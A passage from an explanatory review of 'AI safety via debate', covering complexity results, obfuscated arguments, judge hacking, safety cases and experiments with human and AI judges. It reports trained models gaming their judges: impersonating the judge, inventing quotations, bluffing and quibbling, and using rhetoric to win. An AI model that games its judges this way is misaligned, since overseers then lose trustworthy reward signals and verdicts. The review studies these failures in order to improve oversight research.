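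If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy. Training should then lead towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether lies are harder to defend in a particular setting is an empirical question. They also assume that training will find this equilibrium and stay near it.

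### What a judge could decide with perfect play

To study how much a debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer questions in P by itself, and it can decide those in NP if a model supplies a solution for it to check.

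Now suppose Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$. With perfect play, Alice wins if there is a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob says:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Each further pair of statements adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, which may take far too long to do directly.

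A debate about counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question whose answer she couldn't calculate. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 97 and 76, her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, perhaps whether 1,001 is prime. The judge can confirm that it isn't, because it equals 7 × 143. For a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers, which nobody could count through, the debaters need only 100 halvings.

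The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, always finding the best available statement however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the designer can choose a suitable judging program for each problem, though a designer can't choose a human judge's abilities this way. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. It shows that limited supervision need not limit what models can learn from debate, but it doesn't show that people and real models will reach the right verdicts.

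Human judges don't need to understand every term in a dispute, as long as they can check the final step. The paper's example is a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor may still see that it follows from the agreed points that the free functor is unique.

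### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup*, looked for dishonest strategies that reliably win. They used expert debaters as stand-ins for powerful models. One debater was always honest, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. Later that year, Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many difficult steps that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one.

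Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If Alice splits each range into ten parts and only one contains a factor, Bob's chance of guessing correctly three times in a row is 1 in 1,000.

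The judge could run the Miller–Rabin test herself in this case, but most difficult questions have no such shortcut. She also can't reject every long argument in which Bob finds no flaw, because she would also reject correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's work with debaters, so the problem isn't limited to artificial examples.

### Requiring the whole argument in advance

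In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limit the debaters' computation, which the original theory assumed was unlimited. They prove that, for the problems their method covers, the debater with the right answer can win within this limit, whatever the opponent does.

To get this guarantee, Alice has to write out her whole argument before the debate, in steps that a person could judge, so that she can't hide a flaw by splitting her claims further during the debate. In the software example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

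This makes the method unsuitable when the full argument is too long to write out. It also removes much of the appeal of debate, which is that the debaters develop only the part of the argument they disagree about.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the debaters narrow their dispute without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in the next round. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's reward for that round is

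$$s\,(t-p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability that the claim is true, and $t$ is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 otherwise. The value of $s$ is 1 if Alice said the probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob gets the opposite reward. In earlier rounds, the reward depends on whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous ones.

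Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says the probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. To come out ahead on average, she would have to know something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

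The proof shows that Bob doesn't need much more computation than Alice to find probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Alice also gets a reward at the start that tends to be higher when her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. Once she can't gain from Bob's errors, she does best by giving the right answer as often as possible.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't cause a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number $\rho$. If each subclaim has at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

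For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most studies do. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the positive studies to remove the majority, which gives $\rho=4$. But if a literature review counts as correct only when all 50 of its claims are true, $\rho$ is 50, because a 1% chance of error in each claim can add up to a 50% chance that at least one is wrong.

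If an honest prover's argument is unstable, she may lose even though she is right. A dishonest prover can't exploit this, because the estimator's guarantee doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some correct arguments will lose because the method can't distinguish them from false ones with the same structure.

The guarantees weaken for deep arguments. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. With five levels, this bound is 1/4,096 for $\rho=4$. For $\rho=50$ it is less than one in 15 billion, so training would have to detect tiny differences in reward. The bound on Bob's computation also grows at least eightfold for each extra subclaim at a level. Real models might need less computation than this worst-case bound, but the theory gives no reason to expect the method to work well when each step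 splits into dozens of subclaims.

The published proof has also changed because three researchers, who have since become co-authors, found an error in the main theorem. The error came from how the earlier version defined stability. The guarantees given here are from the corrected version of July 2026.

### How little of the transcript the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how much of a debate a judge needs to inspect. They define the debate query complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does. Their main theorem is

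$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}$$

where $n$ is the length of the input in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information for each input length. The theorem therefore means that if an efficient debate can settle a problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input adds only a constant number to this bound.

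The proof uses a method called cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that would settle the question. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of $s$ simple logical operations with two inputs each, the judge reads $\log_2 s$ bits to find the disputed operation, then its two inputs and its claimed output:

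$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log_2 s+3$$

For a calculation of a million operations, this is about 23 bits, and for a trillion operations, about 43. The paper's figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is the minimum when every bit of the input matters, and the judge may need more if the calculation is long. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read would save at most a few bits.

This matters because oversight takes a lot of human time. Checking a literature review's 50 claims at ten minutes each would take an evaluator more than eight hours. If Bob points out a false claim, she can check it in ten minutes.

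But people can't judge a claim from a few isolated bits. They have to read the surrounding text and know what the terms mean, so the number of bits doesn't directly tell us how long judging takes. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who can write very long transcripts and always find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read as little if the debaters' computation were limited. With obfuscated arguments, Bob might not be able to identify the wrong step.

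### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

A debate that narrows to one claim depends on a single verdict from the judge. This is an advantage if she makes random mistakes, because small chances of error don't add up over many claims. But the debaters influence which claim she judges, and a dishonest debater can steer towards one she will get wrong.

Researchers call this judge hacking. Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed it in a 2026 paper on debates that repeatedly split a question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that this analysis shows systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. A judge's average accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that a debate is safe, and it matters less than her accuracy on the worst claims a dishonest debater could lead her to.

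Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the claims that could end a debate, and Alice can construct her false argument in 20 ways, each ending in a different claim. If the judge's mistakes fall on claims at random, there is a 64% chance that the judge would wrongly accept at least one of the 20. Alice wins if she knows of such a claim and Bob can't steer the debate away from it.

Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion instead of by its logic. They suggest that debate works above some level of judging ability, but that people may be below it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, so Bob may find the right objection and still lose.

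Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could make judge hacking harder if the jurors have different biases. Suppose five judges in the example above each get a different random 5% of claims wrong. A majority would be wrong about 0.12% of claims, and the chance that one of Alice's 20 arguments succeeds would fall from 64% to about 2%. If all five judges made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 64%.

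AI models serving as jurors are likely to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested models on judging whether answers were correct, the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues list four open questions from the paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata: how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to combine people with AI models. Discussion could help a juror who noticed the flaw persuade the others, but a confident majority might talk her out of it.

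### Using debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a model trained through debate. It depends on four conditions:

- The model has become good at the debate game.
- Doing well at the game means that the model is mostly honest.
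- The model doesn't become much less honest after deployment.
- The setting can tolerate some mistakes.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second condition, which could still fail through judge hacking or obfuscated arguments. A developer would need other evidence for the remaining conditions. For instance, a model that behaves honestly in every training debate might not do so in unfamiliar situations after deployment. The fourth condition rules out uses where a single error would be catastrophic, since even a successful debate procedure may sometimes give the wrong verdict.

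Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They wrote the sketch partly to identify the research that a convincing case would require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for often trying to justify a system after its developer has built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, this would mean looking for judge hacking while designing the procedure, before training a model with it.

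### Choosing the rules

A developer can assign opposing answers to the debaters or let them choose. Irving and colleagues prefer a free choice, because then no model has to defend an answer it believes is false. Assigned answers guarantee a disagreement and let researchers measure how often the right answer wins, but they also reward one model for arguing convincingly for a false answer. In either case, the debaters should commit to their answers before they start arguing, so that a dishonest debater can't change its answer to fit what the judge seems to believe.

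The developer also decides whether the debaters take turns or write at the same time. Taking turns lets each debater respond immediately but may give the last speaker an advantage. When they write at the same time, every reply comes one round late. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds, because previous research had found that judges could favour the second speaker. They also presented each debate in both orders.

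More rounds let the debaters narrow their dispute further. If each round halves the disputed part of a 1,000-step argument, they need about ten rounds to reach a single step, while three rounds would leave 125. Longer debates take more of the judge's time, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) report in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that stopping too soon is a common cause of wrong verdicts. They suggest requiring another round whenever the judge has read only one round or has just changed her mind.

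Length limits force debaters to choose their best points. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn to keep people's attention. An overly strict limit favours false claims that are quick to make but slow to refute. If the debaters can't settle a question within the limit, Irving and colleagues would let one of them win by admitting this and showing why. Without that rule, the judge would have to reward a definite answer that neither debater can justify.

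Finally, debaters need a way to show evidence that they can't falsify. If two models disagree about whether a coin landed on heads and nobody can reveal the coin, the judge can't learn anything from their debate. For written sources, the developer can let the debaters quote passages and have a program check each quotation against the original. The judge should also be able to see the surrounding text, since an accurate quotation can still mislead. Honest debaters also need to choose passages well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the wrong verdicts in their debates to poor arguments by the debater with the right answer, and those arguments were poor mainly because the debater had chosen the wrong quotations. They also tried letting the judge ask questions after each round, which lets her request evidence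 that neither debater has shown.

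## How debate performs with human judges and in training

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 people 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. People saw either the story alone, the story with short quotations that experienced writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with both the quotations and the writers' arguments. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

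The writers had argued for each answer separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. The researchers picked the 16 most accurate judges from a pilot study and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals, which is not a significant difference.

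Judges in both of those experiments could look at the story themselves. Michael and colleagues instead showed the text only to the debaters, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also hid the text from judges, and people judging debates between AI models answered correctly up to 88% of the time.

When debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge, she learns something from every quotation that she couldn't have known. Debate may not have this advantage elsewhere. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, AI judges on tasks with no hidden text didn't consistently do better after a debate than when they answered directly. Debate could make a judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

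### Judges who start with opposing beliefs

People often have an opinion before a debate begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that was right half the time.

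| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The advantage was larger among mainstream judges because they did so badly after consultancy, and the difference between the groups was not significant in a model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person. These results therefore don't show that debate suits mainstream judges better.

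Consultancy did harm because judges tended to believe the consultant. When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge abandoned it about half the time. In a debate, the judge would also have heard someone defend the right answer.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but not enough to rely on. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so judges who had talked to a consultant would have scored better by reporting 50% every time. Even after a debate, a judge with 70% accuracy would have scored 0.21 by always reporting 70% confidence, so varying their confidence from answer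 to answer did not improve judges' scores.

### Five experiments on unfamiliar science

The judges in that study had lived through the pandemic. Carro and colleagues wanted topics people had weaker opinions about, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

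Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds. The researchers used 507 people's judgements across five experiments, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy:

| What happened | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
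| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

Only the first rise, from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

A starting accuracy of 41.3% is worse than guessing, and the experiment's design explains why. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit a false belief about the topic as a whole. Somebody who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will naturally doubt that the government banned their flights. They then kept roughly equal numbers of people with the true and the false general belief, removing some responses at random if one group was too large. Of the 47 judges in the first experiment who held the true belief, 61.7% chose the right statement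 before the debate. Of the 45 who held the false belief, only 20% did. Together that gives

$$\frac{47\times0.617+45\times0.20}{92}\approx 0.413$$

The design let the researchers see whether debate corrects false beliefs and whether it also leads people to abandon true ones. But it makes the rise harder to interpret, because people who start at 41% and simply guess again will move towards 50% without learning anything. And 57.6% of 92 judges is not by itself clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin flips would land at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

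Individual judges' changes of answer are better evidence. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If judges had just been guessing again, the two rates would have been about the same. The rates were similar in consultancy, where 41% of wrong judges and 44% of right ones changed their answers. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100, without making them more accurate.

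The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the two discussion experiments, judges gained 11.0 and 3.8 points after reading the same kind of debate, before they talked to anyone. Across all three groups, 324 judges went from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about ten points is probably a fairer estimate than the 16 points from the first experiment alone.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about the rest of a topic. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4% on these related questions and 57.6% on the questions that the debaters had discussed. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. The 58.4% was not significantly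 above chance, and the difference between the two results could plausibly have been as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

Judges' confidence after the debate helped show which verdicts to keep. Across the debate and human-discussion experiments, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. A developer could use the lower threshold and send debates that don't meet it to other judges.

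The statements in these experiments are easy to understand once someone explains the facts. The researchers wrote them without having experts check them and assigned the debaters' positions in advance. Evaluating a long proof or a research plan would test judges in ways that choosing between two sentences can't.

### Juries of people and juries of models

Theorists have suggested juries as a defence against judge hacking. Carro and colleagues tested this with people by afterwards putting judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 groups in all. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant under both methods.

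It is easy to read too much into the difference between the two voting rules, which comes to two groups out of 72. The benefit of voting over a single judge is also modest. If individual judges are right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3(0.586)^2-2(0.586)^3\approx 0.63$$

which is about what the researchers observed. The developer pays for three judges and gets roughly four points of accuracy.

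Small-group discussions of three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, left people almost exactly as accurate as before. Talking to two AI models that took opposite sides also made little difference. If these results hold up, a developer would do better to collect separate votes than to hold group discussions.

AI judges behaved quite differently from people. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy in choosing the right statement from 84.8% to 90.4%, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop narrowly missed significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

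The researchers think debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. The AI judges had probably met most of the relevant facts in training, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. To create room for correction, the researchers told some AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. These judges may have been following their instructions instead of weighing the arguments, which makes them doubtful substitutes for people with real beliefs.

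When copies of one model formed a jury, discussion tended to spread the majority's view whether or not it was right. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In juries of seven drawn at random from five models, with different assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment varied the models and personalities together, so it's unclear which mattered. Increasing a jury from three members to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

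### Rhetoric that moves judges

Debaters in these studies mostly argued from evidence, but a model that learns to win might also learn to use rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested debates in which one side used rhetoric. In each of four detective stories with known culprits, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any.

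The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

- Putting favourable information first, so that it anchors the judge's later thinking.
- Using logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument.
- Adding professional-sounding jargon.
- Making the argument longer.

They applied each technique twice to each side of each story. Including one unaltered debate per story, this made 68 debates, and 369 people each judged one.

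Judges moved towards the side with the altered arguments by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. This shift is measured from a neutral position, so switching the rhetoric from one side to the other would change a debater's chance of winning by about 17 points. That is large compared with the roughly ten points judges gained from debate in the science experiments, although the tasks were very different.

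No technique had a significant effect by itself. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, each with a wide margin of error because relatively few people saw each technique. The study therefore supports the claim that rhetoric can sway judges but doesn't show which kind a developer should guard against.

The choice of debates probably made the effect larger. The researchers had six AI models judge every altered debate and rewrote it until at least one model switched towards the altered side and none switched away. Unscreened rhetoric might have less effect. But training would also favour whatever persuades the judge, and it would involve far more variations. Both debaters could learn the same tricks in training, and the effects might cancel out. The study altered only one side at a time, so it doesn't show whether they would.

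People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Neither finding shows cause and effect, since more careful readers may be better both at noticing manipulation and physical evidence and at judging the case. Still, a developer could easily test a form on which judges name the piece of evidence that decided their verdict.

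Judges were also right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second. That debater spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. The gap may therefore just mean that two of the mysteries were harder, rather than that judges preferred the first speaker.

### Training models to win debates

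None of the experiments above with AI debaters and human judges, on COVID-19, science or detective stories, trained the debaters to win over those judges. Such training could make debate work better, because a stronger debater finds flaws that a weaker one misses, or worse, because a stronger debater also finds the judge's weaknesses.

An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading questions and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. It compared debate with double consultancy, in which two models each defend an answer but train as consultants instead of opponents. When each model gets one turn, the judge sees two arguments and no replies in either setup. Judges were equally accurate with both before training, but by the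 end they were more accurate with models trained as opponents. This suggests that competing taught the models to argue in a way that helps the judge.

Those models had to defend whichever answer they received. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a group at Google DeepMind instead trained a model to find the answer itself. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems as "Alice" and criticised the solutions as "Bob". The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that didn't change during training.

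The judge read the problem, Alice's solution and Bob's critique, and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward $r$ was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was $1-r$. Alice and Bob could each reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique, and with training on a verifiable reward. Training on that reward shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge of final answers.

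With RLAIF, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge by declaring problems flawed, writing with unearned authority, and inserting text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

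To track how well the judge told right from wrong, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones, the coefficient is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The coefficient equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its coefficient is 0.40. If it later accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77%, but its coefficient drops to 0.24 because it now accepts nearly every answer.

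This coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but no longer impersonated anyone.

### How much of the gap debate closed

On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues express the improvement as the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the weak method and the ideal one that the new method covers:

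$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 0.45$$

A value of 0 would mean that debate was no better than RLAIF, and 1 that it was as good as having the answers. Debate recovered 45% of the gap, but the gap is small, so this was a gain of only two percentage points. The ratio is also quite uncertain. The 77.3% comes from a single training run, and if the true figure were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.9%, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

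The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

They consider the stability of the result more important than its peak, which seems right. Someone training a model on mathematics can track its accuracy and stop when it is highest, but someone training a model to write literature reviews has no such measure and will probably stop too early or too late. Stopping late lost much of the gain with RLAIF, while accuracy with debate stayed near its peak for many more steps.

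Debate training took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch of examples trained Alice's solutions and partly because the researchers had to make smaller adjustments at each step to keep the two roles balanced.

Two simpler methods did worse than plain RLAIF. One asked the judge which of two solutions was better, as developers usually ask human evaluators. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. The other required Alice to write short numbered steps, which lowered accuracy from the start, perhaps because the format took effort that the model needed for the mathematics. Using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice also failed to improve on RLAIF.

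### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate because the judge preferred the longer text. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward is close to zero either way, so training can't teach her to solve the problem.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. This kept the game balanced, but it also stops Bob from explaining an error that needs more than 150 words, as errors in hard material often do. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts them.

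The word limit didn't make Bob honest. The researchers had told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because he was rewarded when Alice lost. He pointed out steps that she had really skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won him a vote or two but seldom a majority. The judge could recognize most of them as quibbles, and this protected the training.

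This protection was much weaker when the judge was less capable. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice give a rebuttal raised her accuracy almost to its level in debate with the normal judge. A rebuttal had not helped in preliminary tests with the normal judge, so a developer might add rounds only when the judge is struggling.

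A separate test suggests that the judge limits what a good critic can achieve. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for judging Alice's answers correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too resistant to persuasion.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells, Velja and colleagues had a less encouraging result in 2026 when they also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Alice's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and did so more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve and check most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting short its private reasoning. That may be why the results differed, but the two experiments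 also used different models and training methods. Since Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over when they set no word limit, the safest reading is that debate training can succeed or fail depending on small choices in the rules.

### From AI judges to human judges

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems, so a program could check every answer and they could see exactly when the judge was wrong. Their results show that adding an opponent can keep a fixed, fallible judge useful as a source of reward for much longer. The mechanism doesn't require a machine judge, and people do benefit from hearing both sides, at least on simple factual questions.

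However, the judge in this experiment could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, not far below the peak of about 75% for the trained model it supervised. An evaluator with no training in a field might be unable to answer any of the questions she has to judge. The weakened judge is more like that evaluator, and the critic's bluffs worked on that judge.

People would also fail in different ways. The judge and the debaters came from the same model family and learned from similar data, so the judge's blind spots may not resemble a person's. Limiting critiques to 100 words countered this judge's bias toward long texts, but it wouldn't stop a critic from misleading a person with jargon or a fallacy.

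A mathematical answer is also either right or wrong. On tasks where experts disagree about what a good answer is, it may be much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. But mathematics may have put debate at a disadvantage in one respect, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. When Bob found a real gap in Alice's reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether her answer was correct anyway. The task would be easier if the judge could mark down the faulty reasoning itself.

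The AI judge also voted eight times on every solution throughout training, which is more verdicts than any group of people could give. A developer who wanted human verdicts would have to train a reward model on a sample of them, and the debaters could then exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the human judges'. None of the experiments trained debaters on human verdicts. The ones with human judges tested debate without optimising the debaters against those judges, and the mathematics experiment optimised them against an AI judge.

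## Testing an oversight procedure before relying on it

When no program can grade a piece of work, a developer who wants to judge it by debate, critiques or another procedure needs some other way to find out whether the procedure's verdicts are right.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can mark afterwards. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowman and colleagues describe the test in roughly these steps:

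1. Researchers choose a task on which experts do well, while the model and the non-experts do badly on their own.
2. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it or retrain it, but they can't use any help from experts, including anything the experts have already written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. The experts mark the model's work and compare it with the work of a model that they have supervised themselves.
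5. The researchers revise the procedure and repeat the test until they can say whether it works, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are.

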